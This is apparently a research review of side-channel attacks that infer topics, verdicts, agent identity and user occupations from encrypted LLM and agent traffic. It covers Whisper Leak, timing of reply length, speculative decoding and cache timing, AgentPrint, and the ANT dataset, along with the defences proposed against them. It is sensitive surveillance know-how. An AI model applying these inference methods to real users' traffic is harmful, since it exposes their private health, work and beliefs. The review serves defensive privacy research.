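Bar Or preferred not to stream when nobody is waiting to read the text, as in software that sorts files or labels pictures. This is true of much of the traffic between a harness and its model. The harness usually needs the complete tool call before it can act, so it gains little from receiving the call in pieces. An observer can still see the total size and arrival time of a reply sent in one piece, but not the sequence of packet sizes and times that the classifiers used.

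### Disclosure, and what followed

McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025 and held back publication until November. Four companies had made changes by then:

- OpenAI and xAI acted in August. OpenAI introduced its obfuscation field, while the paper does not describe xAI's fix.
- Mistral followed in September with a field called "p", which has a similar effect.
- Microsoft rated the risk as moderate and added padding to its Azure-hosted models in October.

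Other providers declined to make changes, and several never replied. The researchers chose not to name these providers, according to Live Science's *Popular AI chatbots have an alarming encryption flaw*. The researchers report notifying 28 providers, but their results cover 28 models on 11 hosts. Seven of those hosts are missing from the list of fixes: Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Groq and Lambda. Their absence does not establish that any of them refused to make changes or that their products lacked protection. The NetEcho survey found both padding and grouping in Anthropic's and Google's own chatbots, whereas McDonald and Bar Or tested developer interfaces.

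Press coverage sometimes overstated the attack. Live Science called it a "man-in-the-middle attack" and wrote that the researchers could reconstruct plausible sentences. The attack only observes traffic, and it was Weiss and colleagues who reconstructed sentences. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no indication that anyone had used the attack outside research. This is weak evidence that no one has, since a passive observer leaves no trace for a user to find. Bar Or also pointed out that someone could store traffic now and train a classifier later. Padding that a provider added in August 2025 does not protect conversations recorded before then.

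Microsoft advises users to avoid highly sensitive subjects on untrusted networks, choose providers that have added protection, turn off streaming where possible, and consider a VPN, which sends traffic through an encrypted tunnel to the VPN company's server. A VPN hides the AI service's address from a café's Wi-Fi operator, but the VPN company can still record the traffic to and from the service.

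Later research has tried to identify several kinds of request instead of a single subject. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026) collected Whisper Leak with related work, including a study that also proposed padding packets and grouping tokens. Pouryousef and colleagues then sent 60 prompts, 100 times each, to ten self-hosted models. Their classifier used the encrypted traffic to sort the prompts into six categories, such as summaries, code and mathematical reasoning, with a mean accuracy of 76.7%, compared with about 17% for guessing. These categories are easier to tell apart than the topics a censor needs to distinguish, because a summary and a mathematical proof differ in length and pace far more than two legal questions do. Because the researchers used their own servers, the result also does not show how well the commercial providers' fixes work.

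## Answer length and decoding speed as clues to a model's verdict

The time a reply takes can let an observer who already knows what an exchange is about make a good guess at its outcome, such as whether a purchasing agent approved an order or a medical assistant found signs of a disease. This can work even if the service sends the reply in one piece instead of streaming it.

### Why a longer explanation can reveal a verdict

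A language model takes roughly the same time to generate each token of an answer. The model reads the prompt much faster, because it processes all of it at once. As an approximation:

response time = fixed delay + number of tokens × time per token

If a model usually explains one verdict at greater length than the other, the response time reveals something about the verdict. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) measured how much it reveals in *Time Will Tell*. They assume an observer who knows which task an application performs and can use the application as an ordinary customer to learn how long typical answers take. From the victim's traffic, the observer gets only the sizes of the encrypted request and reply and the time between them.

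The researchers used 12 tasks from a public dataset, each with two possible answers. In one task, the model had to decide whether two arguments were similar, giving its answer first and then an explanation. The test cases were split evenly between the two classes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Gemma2-9B, a small open model from Google, wrote longer explanations when it found the arguments dissimilar. Over all 12 tasks, guesses based on the number of tokens were right 63% to 67% of the time. One task showed no useful difference.

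The sample answers that developers often include in a prompt could make the leak much worse. When the samples exaggerated the model's own tendency, with long explanations for one class and short ones for the other, the success rate for Gemma2-9B rose to 79%. When the samples countered the tendency, the rate fell to 55%. On five of the tasks, samples that exaggerated the tendency gave rates of 87% for GPT-4o and 93% for GPT-4o mini. A developer could easily write such samples by accident, since a rejection seems to need more explanation than an approval.

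These results are for an observer who knows the exact number of tokens. When the researchers used only response time, the rate for Gemma2-9B on their own machine fell from 79% to 76%. OpenAI's servers were less predictable because the time per token could more than double with load. The researchers tracked the servers' speed with their own requests, and over five days they still identified GPT-4o's verdict 75% of the time.

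Length also revealed the target language of a translation. The same sentence needs more tokens in some languages than in others, partly because the models' vocabularies cover some languages better. For Tower, a translation model that handles ten languages, the observer named the right language 48% of the time after one translation and 83% of the time after 50 translations by the same user. Chinese, Russian and Korean were unmistakable, but the observer often confused Spanish with related languages.

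### An approve-or-reject step

Suppose the box buyer's agent has chosen a supplier, and the service checks the order against the company's spending rules. If the service approves the order, it replies only that the order is within budget. If it rejects the order, it names the broken rule, explains the problem and suggests a change. Assume a fixed delay of half a second and a decoding speed of 50 tokens per second.

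| Verdict | Reply with explanation | Time | Fixed-length reply | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 10 tokens | 0.7 s | "allow" | 0.52 s |
| Reject | 110 tokens | 2.7 s | "block" | 0.52 s |

When the replies include explanations, the observer can tell the verdicts apart by a two-second difference. The fixed-length replies have five letters each and, in this example, one token each, so they don't differ in size or time. However, "approve" is one letter longer than "reject", and encryption would not hide that difference.

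Real explanations vary in length, so some approvals take longer than some rejections. Suppose the observer classifies 80% of approvals and 80% of rejections correctly, and the company rejects 50 of every 1,000 orders. The observer would flag 40 of the rejections, but also 190 of the 950 approvals, so only 17% of the flagged orders would be rejections. The success rates that Zhang and colleagues report come from evenly divided test sets and would not apply to a company that rejects few orders.

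An answer's length could reveal more than the verdict. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model that explains every broken rule will write more when there are more violations, so an unusually long rejection might mean that the order broke several rules.

### Making verdicts look alike

Asking the model for explanations of equal length is an unreliable fix. When Zhang and colleagues prompted for 60-word explanations on three tasks that leaked badly, the observer's success rate fell from 88% to 62% for GPT-4o but rose slightly, from 79% to 80%, for Gemma2-9B. Software that enforces a fixed format does not depend on the model's ability to count words.

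A service could send only the code and keep the explanation in its own log for auditors. But the delay remains if the model still writes the explanation before the service releases the code. Leaving out the explanation might make the verdict less accurate, though this may not matter for simple decisions. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, a 2026 study of safety filters, a small classifier that gave its verdict in one pass performed about as well as a far larger model that reasoned first, but the tests may have been too easy for reasoning to help.

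The time a model takes to give a one-word verdict can still vary if it reasons first. Most major providers hide the full reasoning from the user, but the model must still generate it before the verdict. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes a model producing 2,624 reasoning tokens for one request. At the speed in the invented example, generating them would take 52 seconds. If rejections take more reasoning than approvals, the service would have to hold every verdict until a set time after the request to hide the difference.

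The agent's next action can also reveal the verdict. After "allow", it might contact the supplier and place the order, while after "block" it might ask the buyer for changes. Making all verdicts the same length does not change this later traffic.

*AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, combines several of the necessary measures: fixed output templates, equal-sized blocks and the release of outside requests in fixed time windows. Its designers wanted to stop an agent from deliberately leaking data through message length or timing, but the same measures would also make an honest agent's verdicts harder to infer.

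Researchers have measured very little of this leakage on deployed agents. Zhang and colleagues tested single model calls on dataset questions, without tools, multiple steps or a real approval process. Li and colleagues label their recordings of agent traffic by risk, type of task and step, but not by what the agent decided. The published evidence shows that a verdict can leak through answer length, but not how often this happens in real purchasing, hiring or medical systems.

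### How speculative decoding ties speed to the text

The formula for response time assumes that every token takes equally long. Speculative decoding, the shortcut that makes some services send tokens in uneven groups, breaks that assumption, so the rhythm of a reply can reveal something about its content. In its basic form, a small, fast model drafts text for a large one:

1. The small model proposes the next few tokens, say five.
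2. The large model checks all five in a single pass, which takes much less time than generating them one by one.
3. The large model keeps the tokens up to the first one it disagrees with and supplies its own token at that point.
4. The small model starts a new draft from there.

A step yields one token if the large model rejects the first drafted token, and at least five in about the same time if it accepts the entire draft. A stock phrase such as "please let me know if" might take one step, while an unusual product code might take one step per token.

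An observer can see this pattern in the size or timing of packets. If the service sends each step's tokens together, successful drafts produce larger packets. If it sends every token separately, successful drafts produce several packets in quick succession, followed by a pause.

### What timing revealed in 2024

Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, studied the pauses. They first tested speculative decoding and related shortcuts on open-source models by requesting either 50 random numbers or the first 50 numbers in order. They limited replies to 150 tokens so that length could not explain the result. Timing distinguished the two requests almost perfectly for every shortcut they tested.

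This test was easy because counting in order is extremely predictable. In a harder test, the observer had to tell medical questions from requests for programming help. After several turns of conversation, the success rate was between 89.5% and 99.8%, depending on the shortcut. This test still used only two topics, which differ greatly in style.

The researchers also found signs that OpenAI had adopted such shortcuts. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered easy and hard requests at the same speed. A preview of GPT-4 Turbo answered easy requests 10% faster than hard ones, and the version released in April 2024 answered them twice as fast as hard ones. The attack worked better on each successive version.

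On Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, the attack at first succeeded only 60% of the time because the service sometimes put several tokens in one packet, which disturbed the timing. But the size of each packet showed how many tokens it held, and when the researchers took this into account, they could tell their two requests apart every time.

Results from the ChatGPT website were weaker. Using packet sizes and timing together, the researchers distinguished medical from programming questions about 80% of the time after one reply, compared with 50% for guessing. They identified a reply's language from ten options just under half the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

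An observer would also have had to keep the classifier up to date. Over a month, the attack on Claude stayed effective, but the one on GPT-4 slowly got worse. The attack on GPT-3.5 worked for weeks and then suddenly did no better than chance, presumably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model.

### Identifying one question among fifty

Packet sizes were a steadier signal than pauses. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) imagined an observer trying to learn which of 50 questions a patient has asked a medical chatbot. The observer has already recorded replies to all 50. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. The table shows the paper's main results for four forms of speculative decoding, at a low temperature and at a higher one, which makes the wording more random.

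| Method | Source of the draft | Correct at temperature 0.3 | Correct at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | Stored text from earlier conversations | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Word sequences the model produced earlier | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | The large model's own internal layers | 77.6% | 24.0% |

The first three ran on the researchers' own hardware. EAGLE ran with vLLM, widely used software for serving models, on a cloud server more than 1,500 miles from the user. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, reports accuracy above 90% for vLLM, but the highest accuracy with vLLM was 77.6%.

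The attack identified the disease about as often when all 50 questions began with "What are the symptoms of", so it did not rely only on differences in the form of the question. But it depended heavily on the attacker knowing the exact questions. When another model rephrased them, accuracy fell to 40% or less for REST and 20% or less for LADE and BiLD.

In another test, the observer trained on a separate list of common diseases. The attack picked a disease with symptoms similar to those of the real one 23% to 36% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. An observer might learn that a patient has a heart problem, but not reliably which one.

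On the cloud server, Wei and colleagues compared an attack based on packet sizes with a timing attack modelled on Carlini and Nasr's. The timing attack identified the question 14.4% of the time at best, and 6.4% when they simulated a busy server. The earlier study's near-perfect timing results came from choosing between two requests, and timing is evidently much less useful when there are 50.

Both studies also describe active attacks, in which someone who can submit or influence prompts extracts private data from systems that use these shortcuts.

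### Defences against speculative decoding leaks

The padding that providers added after the token-length attack may not hide these patterns. If a service pads every token to the same length, a packet with three tokens is still three times as large as a packet with one. Wei and colleagues tested this kind of padding at temperature 0.3 and still identified the question about 80% of the time for BiLD and 40% to 50% for LADE.

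They then tried three defences that act on whole packets, at temperature 0.8. The figures show how often the observer still identified the question.

| Method | No defence | Random padding, up to 48 bytes | Constant padding to 1,024 bytes | Tokens from 20 steps sent together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LADE | 65.6% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 9.2% |
| REST | 100% | 27.2% | 2.0% | 52% |
| BiLD | 49.2% | 4.8% | 2.0% | 11.2% |

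Constant padding reduced accuracy to or near the 2% expected by chance. It also made the text in each packet 230 times larger, not counting the wrapper around the text. Carlini and Nasr found a wrapper of about 150 bytes per token in Claude's traffic. If each packet had one such wrapper, constant padding would make the whole packet only about eight times larger.

Random padding used less data, at five to eight times the original text, and protected LADE and BiLD almost as well. It protected REST much less, because REST's patterns are so regular that some of the signal remains despite the noise.

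Sending the tokens from several steps together adds no data, but it delays the text. If a step takes 50 milliseconds, grouping 20 steps means new text appears once a second, which a reader would notice.

All three defences leave some timing visible. With constant padding, an observer can still count the packets, measure the pauses between them and see when the reply ends. The 2% result applies to an attack that relied on packet sizes, so it doesn't rule out a weaker attack based on timing.

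Carlini and Nasr proposed sending one token at fixed intervals, with an empty message whenever no token is ready. An interval of 10 milliseconds would add almost no delay but would increase the data sent by 50% to 300%. At 80 milliseconds, the extra data would fall below 10%, and each token would arrive 4 to 13 milliseconds later on average. This hides the rhythm of the reply, but a long rejection would still take longer than a short approval unless the service kept sending empty messages after the last token.

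These results describe services and models from 2024, which providers have since changed or replaced. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) reported that speculative decoding leaked information through the size and timing of traffic in public services. More recently, Pouryousef and colleagues found that packet patterns and timing revealed the type of request better than the total amount of data did, but they tested their own servers. *Speedbumps* (2026), a study of attacks that slow speculative decoding, still cites the two 2024 papers as its evidence for the privacy leak. Researchers have largely not measured how much the shortcuts reveal in today's commercial services.

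### Cache timing: when the observer is another customer

Speed can also leak information to someone who never sees the victim's traffic. If customers share a cache of reusable computations, one customer can infer from a quick first token that another recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. This reveals part of the prompt, such as a patient's name, but not the model's verdict.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) detected prompt caches at eight of 17 providers, seven of which shared them among all customers for at least one model. For two models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the audit found sharing only within an organisation. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) recommends tying each cache entry to the authenticated user so that no one else's request can match it, but the provider must then repeat work whenever two customers send the same text.

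*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) keeps the shared store but hides its effect on speed. It counts how many different continuations a customer tries after the same private opening, because someone guessing a secret has to try many more than an ordinary user does. By default, it answers the first continuation at normal speed. If a second follows soon after, it delays the replies until they look as slow as replies to a prompt that is not in the store.

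Suppose the first three pieces of a reply are ready after 150, 180 and 215 milliseconds, and an unstored prompt would take 418 milliseconds to produce its first piece. Mirage adds 268 milliseconds to all three, so they arrive after 418, 448 and 483 milliseconds. The gaps of 30 and 35 milliseconds between them stay the same. If Mirage delayed only the first piece, all three would arrive in a burst, which would show that the delay was artificial.

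Yan and Zhang tested Mirage against three published attacks on three models. The most successful attack recovered 92% of its targets without a defence, but no attack recovered more than 0.4% with Mirage. Giving each customer a separate store worked about as well, but on the largest model it made ordinary users wait about 45% longer for the first token. Mirage added less than 1.5% to the wait for prompts that contained nothing private. *Isonomy* (2026), another new defence, warns that a test with a single cut-off can underestimate the leak, because a short match can change the spread of response times more than their average.

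Mirage does not address the leaks that a network observer exploits. It preserves the gaps between pieces, and with them any timing pattern that speculative decoding creates. Yan and Zhang also explicitly exclude leaks through the number of tokens. If the box buyer's rejection takes two seconds longer to write than an approval, that difference remains after Mirage delays both.

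## AgentPrint: which agent is in use, and who is using it

The signals described so far come mostly from single replies. A whole session with an agent also has a larger pattern of messages, tool calls, waits and downloads. AgentPrint, the attack that Zhang and colleagues describe in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, uses this pattern to recognise which cloud-hosted agent is in use and what it is doing. It then uses the set of agents a person relies on to infer their occupation. The evidence for recognising agents is fairly strong, at least under laboratory conditions, but the evidence for inferring occupations is much weaker.

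### Why an agent's traffic has a recognisable pattern

The researchers distinguish agents from chatbots by two properties: multimodality, meaning that their output is varied, and processuality, meaning that they work in steps. An image or a file usually contains far more data than a paragraph of text, so the size of a download can suggest what the agent has produced. The length of a wait can suggest which tool it used. Recordings of six activities illustrate both effects.

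| Activity | Pattern in the encrypted traffic |
|---|---|
| Web search | A surge while the agent retrieves pages, then another while it summarises them |
| Diagram creation | Text describing the layout, one call to an outside service, a long quiet period, then several requests from the user's browser |
| Literature search | A quick call to an outside service, then a long summary and several browser requests |
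| Writing and running code | A long exchange in many steps |
| Image generation | A text description, a wait, then a large surge for the image |
| Text-only conversation | A fairly even flow |

Padding individual tokens does little to hide these patterns, because a few extra bytes per message cannot disguise a large image or a long wait. AgentPrint chose its agents from a ranking dated August 30, 2024, months after OpenAI had patched ChatGPT against the token-length attack, so its own attack probably worked despite that fix.

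### How the researchers collected the traffic

The agents were GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI introduced in late 2023. Anyone can create one by writing instructions, uploading reference files and choosing tools. The tools run on OpenAI's servers, so an observer on the user's network sees only the user's connection to ChatGPT and whatever the browser loads from other sites.

The researchers selected 50 of the most popular GPTs and prepared 150 prompts for each, designed to trigger its special abilities. A script opened the agents in a browser, sent the prompts and recorded the traffic, producing 7,311 usable recordings.

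The researchers made recognition harder by giving agents with similar functions the same prompts and by preferring single requests to long conversations, which would have revealed more. They also made it easier by excluding GPTs that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT and discarding text-only conversations of fewer than 500 characters.

The paper points out that an email-writing agent might answer a casual health question just as any chatbot would, leaving no distinctive traffic pattern. Real users ask specialised agents such questions, so AgentPrint would probably recognise agents less often in practice than in the experiment.

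### Recognising behaviours and agents

The researchers first trained a classifier to distinguish five behaviours: calling an outside service, analysing a document, generating an image, sending the user to another website and replying in plain text. It was right 94.1% of the time. The main text gives a macro-F1 score of 0.924, while the appendix gives 0.889, apparently for the same test. Both scores are high, but the researchers left out web browsing because it often occurred together with other behaviours. Each label also describes a whole interaction, whereas Li and colleagues later labelled the finer steps within a task.

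Another classifier predicted which agent was in use. The table shows its macro-F1 scores for two amounts of traffic. Random guessing among 50 equally common agents would score about 0.02.

| Traffic the observer can see | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| The user's link to the agent service | 0.824 | 0.812 |
| Everything the browser sends and receives during the session | 0.866 | 0.848 |

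*Detecting Shadow AI* cites the 0.866, the highest of the four. The additional traffic helps because some agents send users to distinctive outside websites. The script followed such links half the time, so the benefit would be smaller for users who rarely click them. Agents that ran code or used unusual outside services were the easiest to recognise, while the classifier often confused general-purpose, text-based agents with one another.

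In the open-world test, only 428 recordings, about 6% of the total, came from unfamiliar agents, the 166 GPTs outside the list. In the ranking the researchers used, agents outside the top 50 accounted for a third of conversations with the 500 most popular GPTs, and about 755,000 GPTs existed by October 2024. An observer of real traffic would encounter unfamiliar agents much more often than in the test, and would probably get more false matches.

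The scores also depend on the 50 agents being about equally common. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 sessions involve a medical-diagnosis agent. With an accuracy of 86.7%, the classifier would identify about 87 of them. If it spread each agent's misclassified sessions evenly over the other 49 agents, it would also attribute about 270 unrelated sessions to the diagnosis agent, and about three-quarters of its attributions to that agent would be wrong.

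It is also uncertain how well the classifier would work on human traffic, since the same script produced both the training and the test recordings. *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports that website-fingerprinting classifiers trained only on scripted browsing were less than 10% accurate on traffic from people. The loss of accuracy might be smaller for AgentPrint, because much of the pattern comes from the agent rather than the user, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it on human sessions. They also assumed that the observer could tell when a session began and that the user talked to one agent at a time, without other web activity mixed in.

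### From single sessions to a record of use

To infer a person's occupation, an observer needs to know which agents that person uses over days or weeks. For this part of the study, the researchers simulated those observations instead of recording anyone's traffic. They started with a ranked list of agents for each person and added random errors to match the 0.866 recognition score.

In some ways, a real observer would have an easier task, because a few wrong labels hardly matter if someone uses the same agent 20 times. But repetition would not correct a consistent error, such as always mistaking one writing agent for another. The 0.866 figure also comes from the closed-world test, so the simulation leaves out agents the observer has never seen.

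The observer must also connect the sessions to one person. An internet provider can follow a household's connection for months, but several people may share it. A café's Wi-Fi operator might see a customer for only an hour, which is unlikely to reveal a pattern of use.

### From agents to occupations

AgentPrint infers occupations without training on examples of real users. Instead, it uses O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides 923 occupations into tasks and work activities. A language model judged which of these activities each agent could help with. AgentPrint compares the activities of a person's agents with those of occupational groups, giving more weight to the agents the person uses most. If the box buyer regularly used agents for purchasing, spreadsheets and contracts, AgentPrint would favour groups that do this work.

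The groups come from earlier research that clustered occupations by shared activities. The paper refers to 12 groups but names only 11: managers, teachers, machinists, operators, technologists, medical workers, legal workers, clerks and service workers, scientists and researchers, architects and engineers, and people who work in the arts, media or entertainment. Because the groups are broad, even a correct answer does not distinguish a nurse from a surgeon.

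The main measure is top-3 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right group is among the three that AgentPrint ranks highest:

- For 3,306 simulated users from 551 occupations, it was 73.9%.
- For 5,538 simulated users from all 923 occupations, it was 58.9%.
- For 49 real participants, it was 69.1%.

The 551 occupations are those where language models could help with more than about 40% of the work activities. The researchers chose this cut-off after finding that accuracy rose up to that point and then levelled off, so the 73.9% figure describes the occupations for which AgentPrint works best. The two simulated results imply a top-3 accuracy of about 37% for the remaining 372 occupations.

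### How much better than guessing?

AgentPrint did very well compared with random guessing. Three groups picked at random from 12 would include the right one 25% of the time, or 27% with 11 groups.

However, the groups differ greatly in size. Of the 49 participants, 33 were managers, technologists, or clerks and service workers. Someone who named these three groups for every participant would be right 67.3% of the time, without knowing which agents the participants used. The table compares AgentPrint with always naming the largest groups.

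| People and number of guesses | Random guessing, 12 groups | Always naming the largest groups | AgentPrint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, one guess | 8.3% | 21.2% | 41.2% |
| Simulated users, three guesses | 25.0% | 51.7% | 73.9% |
| Real participants, one guess | 8.3% | 26.5% | 46.3% |
| Real participants, three guesses | 25.0% | 67.3% | 69.1% |

For real participants, AgentPrint's top-3 accuracy was less than two percentage points higher than the simple strategy's. With 49 people, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The results for a single guess are more convincing, with AgentPrint at 46.3% and the simple strategy at 26.5%.

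The comparison is somewhat unfair to AgentPrint, because the simple strategy uses the actual size of each group, which an observer would not know exactly. A fairer measure weights every group equally. On this measure, AgentPrint's top-3 accuracy was 57% for simulated users and 64% for participants, while always naming the same three groups would score 27% and 30%. This suggests that a user's choice of agents carries information about their occupation. But only ten groups had participants, and four of those had just one, so the 64% is a very rough estimate.

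Accuracy also varied widely between groups. Among simulated users, AgentPrint put the right group in its top three guesses for 94% of managers and 91% of medical workers, but only 29% of people in legal services and 14% of machinists. The researchers attribute the low scores to a lack of agents that suit these jobs.

### What simulated users and a survey can show

To simulate users, one language model generated a working day for each occupation, and another chose the five most useful agents for that day from a list of 55. Neither model was given O*NET's tasks and work activities, so they could not simply match agents to the database that AgentPrint uses.

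Even so, a language model also decided which agents suited which activities. All these models may share assumptions about which tools fit a job, for example that a doctor would use a medical research agent. The 73.9% figure therefore partly measures how much language models agree. It shows that agent use would reveal a person's occupational group if people chose agents the way their job descriptions suggest, but it can't show that they do.

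The survey provides more independent evidence because real people chose the agents. Zhang and colleagues recruited the 49 participants through Prolific, a website where researchers find people for paid studies. All had used language models before. They looked at a list of 55 agents, picked the ones they would probably use in their daily work, and ranked their top five.

These answers are stated preferences about work, not records of use. Real traffic might also include agents for recipes, tattoo designs or a child's homework, which would make someone's occupation harder to infer. Many people may use only one or two specialised agents, and AgentPrint was less accurate when it had fewer agents to infer from. The paper never tested the whole inference, from weeks of encrypted traffic to a correct occupation, on anyone.

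### What a single agent can reveal

An observer may not need a long record of use, because using some agents can in itself reveal something about the user. The researchers used a language model to assess 12,432 GPTs, each with more than 1,000 conversations, from their names and descriptions. The model classified 3,184 as directly indicating something about the user's occupation and another 6,817 as giving a weaker hint. It classified far fewer as directly indicating religious belief (159), health (110) or political orientation (25).

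A model made these judgments, and the researchers did not check them against real users. People may also use the same agent for different reasons. The researchers say that the use of a diagnosis agent could reveal that someone is a doctor, but that repeated use could also reveal a medical condition. An observer would not know which was true, but even a wrong guess could harm someone if an insurer acted on it. The researchers also warn of phishing messages tailored to a person's diagnosis, and of companies that monitor competitors' agents to learn about their projects. Agents that run locally carry a related risk. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues inferred personal traits from the websites such agents visit.

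### Proposed countermeasures and later tests

Zhang and colleagues suggest three technical defences: injecting dummy packets, batching transmissions and shaping traffic (changing its timing and volume to hide the pattern). They note that each can add data, delay or inconvenience. The discussion refers to an initial analysis of these defences in the supplementary material, but the appendices do not contain one, so the paper provides no evidence of how well any of them would work against AgentPrint.

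AgentPrint's other results suggest that a defence would have to fill long waits with dummy traffic and make downloads of different kinds look more alike. Sending a few tokens together would not conceal an image download or the wait before it. An agent provider could also load outside content through its own servers, so that a local observer no longer sees separate connections to other websites. This would probably help only a little, since the classifier still scored 0.824 without those connections.

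The researchers also want providers to disclose traffic-based privacy risks in their terms of service, and they want policymakers to cover side channels explicitly in privacy rules. Disclosure would help users only if they could switch to a better-protected service. A legal duty to limit the leak could do more, but the researchers do not say what it should require.

No one appears to have repeated the original experiments. In the closest later test, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026, *Actions Speak Louder than Words*) retrained AgentPrint's classifier on traffic from other agents to predict broad privacy categories. It was right 43% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another. They caution that adapting earlier attacks to their setting may have changed how well those attacks work, and the classifier had a different task, so these results neither confirm nor refute the original ones.

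## The ANT dataset: how much of an agent's plan shows in its traffic

AgentPrint attached one label to each whole interaction, such as generating an image. Following an agent's plan requires recognising the separate steps within a task. Testing whether this is possible requires traffic recordings with a matching log of what the agent was doing at each moment. Li and colleagues published a dataset of this kind, Agent Network Traffic (ANT), in October 2026. In their tests, they recovered a partial outline of what the agents did, with common steps much clearer than rare ones.

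The agents in ANT ran locally, so the recordings contain their traffic to the model and to websites. ANT has no recordings of the connection between a user and a cloud-hosted agent.

### How the researchers matched traffic to steps

The traffic came from OpenAI's Codex, Alibaba's Qwen Code, and Claude Code with three models. The agents worked on 20 tasks, most of them from public benchmarks, in five scenarios.

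| Scenario | Example | Runs | Labelled steps | Most common step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data work | Fixing a bug in a real project | 516 | 8,689 | Writing code (16%) |
| General question answering | Combining facts from several websites | 1,014 | 9,359 | Search (33%) |
| Scientific evidence | Checking a claim against papers | 853 | 5,044 | Search (43%) |
| Operating applications | Booking a train | 315 | 7,587 | Writing code (12%) |
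| Cybersecurity misuse | Attacking a test website | 416 | 9,370 | Retrieving source code (9%) |

Each run had its own isolated network environment, so no other program's traffic got mixed in. The researchers recorded every packet and logged the time of each model call and tool call. They then split the recording at the logged start of each step.

The researchers used a language model to describe each step in the logs in a few words. They then used clustering to merge the 3,295 different descriptions of the 40,049 segments into 47 groups, such as "search", "file reading" and "SQL injection".

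The boundaries between these groups are blurry. A measure of cluster separation, which is near 1 for distinct clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones, was about 0.16. Clustering the same descriptions from different random starting points also gave noticeably different groups. A spot check of 2,000 samples found no substantial errors, but "search" and "information retrieval query" are separate groups, and a classifier that confuses them has made only a minor mistake.

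### Steps and surges in a question-answering run

Li and colleagues plotted the events of one question-answering run by Claude Code above its network traffic. Traffic surged near the start of each step, because each step of the agent's loop typically includes a new exchange with the model. They call these surges bursts, but their use of the term is not limited to packets travelling in one direction.

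In another run, the agent gave a long answer to an ambiguous question. Its log lists a search, a page fetch, a second search and the writing of the answer. In Claude Code, these steps would produce roughly the following traffic.

| Step | What happens | Traffic a local observer can record |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The harness sends the question to the model | An upload to the model's servers and a reply |
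| Search | The model's provider runs the search | More traffic to and from the model's servers |
| Page fetch | The user's machine downloads a page | An address lookup and a download from another site, then more model traffic |
| Second search | The provider searches again | Model traffic only |
| Answer | The model writes the reply | A streamed reply from the model's servers |

According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a single use of the search tool may run up to eight searches before it returns titles and addresses. The fetch tool gives the downloaded page to a small, fast model, which extracts what the agent asked for, so a fetch usually causes model traffic as well as a download. The tool stores each page for 15 minutes by default, so fetching it again within that time may cause no download.

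These patterns depend on how the software is set up. According to Anthropic's *web tools*, a guide to its desktop app, an organisation can have the app contact a search company directly, so each search creates traffic to that company. A classifier trained on traffic from one setup might mislabel searches made under a different one.

### Recognising the kind of task

Li and colleagues tested 13 existing methods of traffic analysis on 209 runs kept out of training. In the first test, which was to name each run's scenario, the weakest method was right 43.1% of the time and the best, NetMamba, 72.7%. Random guessing among the five scenarios would score 20%, and always answering "general question answering" would score 34.4%, because 72 of the 209 runs belonged to that scenario.

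Many errors involved the two scenarios that rely on search. Across all methods, 35% of the scientific-evidence runs were misclassified as general question answering, and 23% of the question-answering runs were misclassified as scientific evidence. Traffic to the model made up a similar share of the total in both, at 57% and 59%. A better method might be able to distinguish them, since the scientific runs had 37% more packets and their connections lasted 60% longer on average.

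The researchers retrained eight of the methods on traffic to the model alone, and average accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points compared with using all traffic. Without the model traffic, average accuracy fell by 4.3 points, although the methods still scored between 39% and 63%.

Less data may have given better results because web downloads vary with the pages an agent opens, which could obscure the rhythm of its work. Most of the eight methods also read only the opening part of a long recording, so large downloads may have pushed later steps past the part they read. Li and colleagues did not test either explanation. If the result holds for other agents, padding on the link to the model would protect the most informative traffic.

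To see how much one step contributes, the researchers erased a typical step from each run, such as a search in a question-answering task. Average accuracy fell by 7.0 points, compared with 3.8 points when they erased a less typical step. The evidence for a scenario is therefore spread over many steps, with somewhat more in the typical ones. The typical steps may also have contained more traffic, which could explain part of the difference.

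Even an observer who could identify every step would face some ambiguity about the task. Using the logs rather than the traffic, Li and colleagues worked out how much of the variation in the mix of steps was linked to each level:

total variation = scenario (35%) + task within the scenario (23%) + individual run (42%)

The order of steps is also a clue to the scenario. Tasks from the same scenario were about 6 to 7% closer to each other in step order than tasks from different scenarios. Shuffling the steps within each run shrank the difference to 1% or less.

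All these scores come from a favourable setting. Every recording was made on one of two servers, and the same agents and tasks appear in both training and testing. The 3,114 runs cover only 659 distinct assignments, and Li and colleagues do not mention keeping all attempts at the same assignment together in either the training or the test set. Some test runs may therefore repeat an assignment that another agent attempted in the training data.

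In *Shortcut in Generalization*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such overlaps by testing NetMamba on two older collections of ordinary network traffic. When the test connections came from machines not in the training data, its macro-F1 score fell from 73% to 24% on one collection and from 99% to 75% on the other. Li and colleagues hid the network addresses from the classifiers, which should reduce this problem. But in a separate experiment by Yu and colleagues with two other methods, overlap between machines still added about 8 points to accuracy even with addresses and other identifying fields masked. The 72.7% for NetMamba is therefore probably higher than an observer would achieve on an unfamiliar network.

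### Recognising single steps

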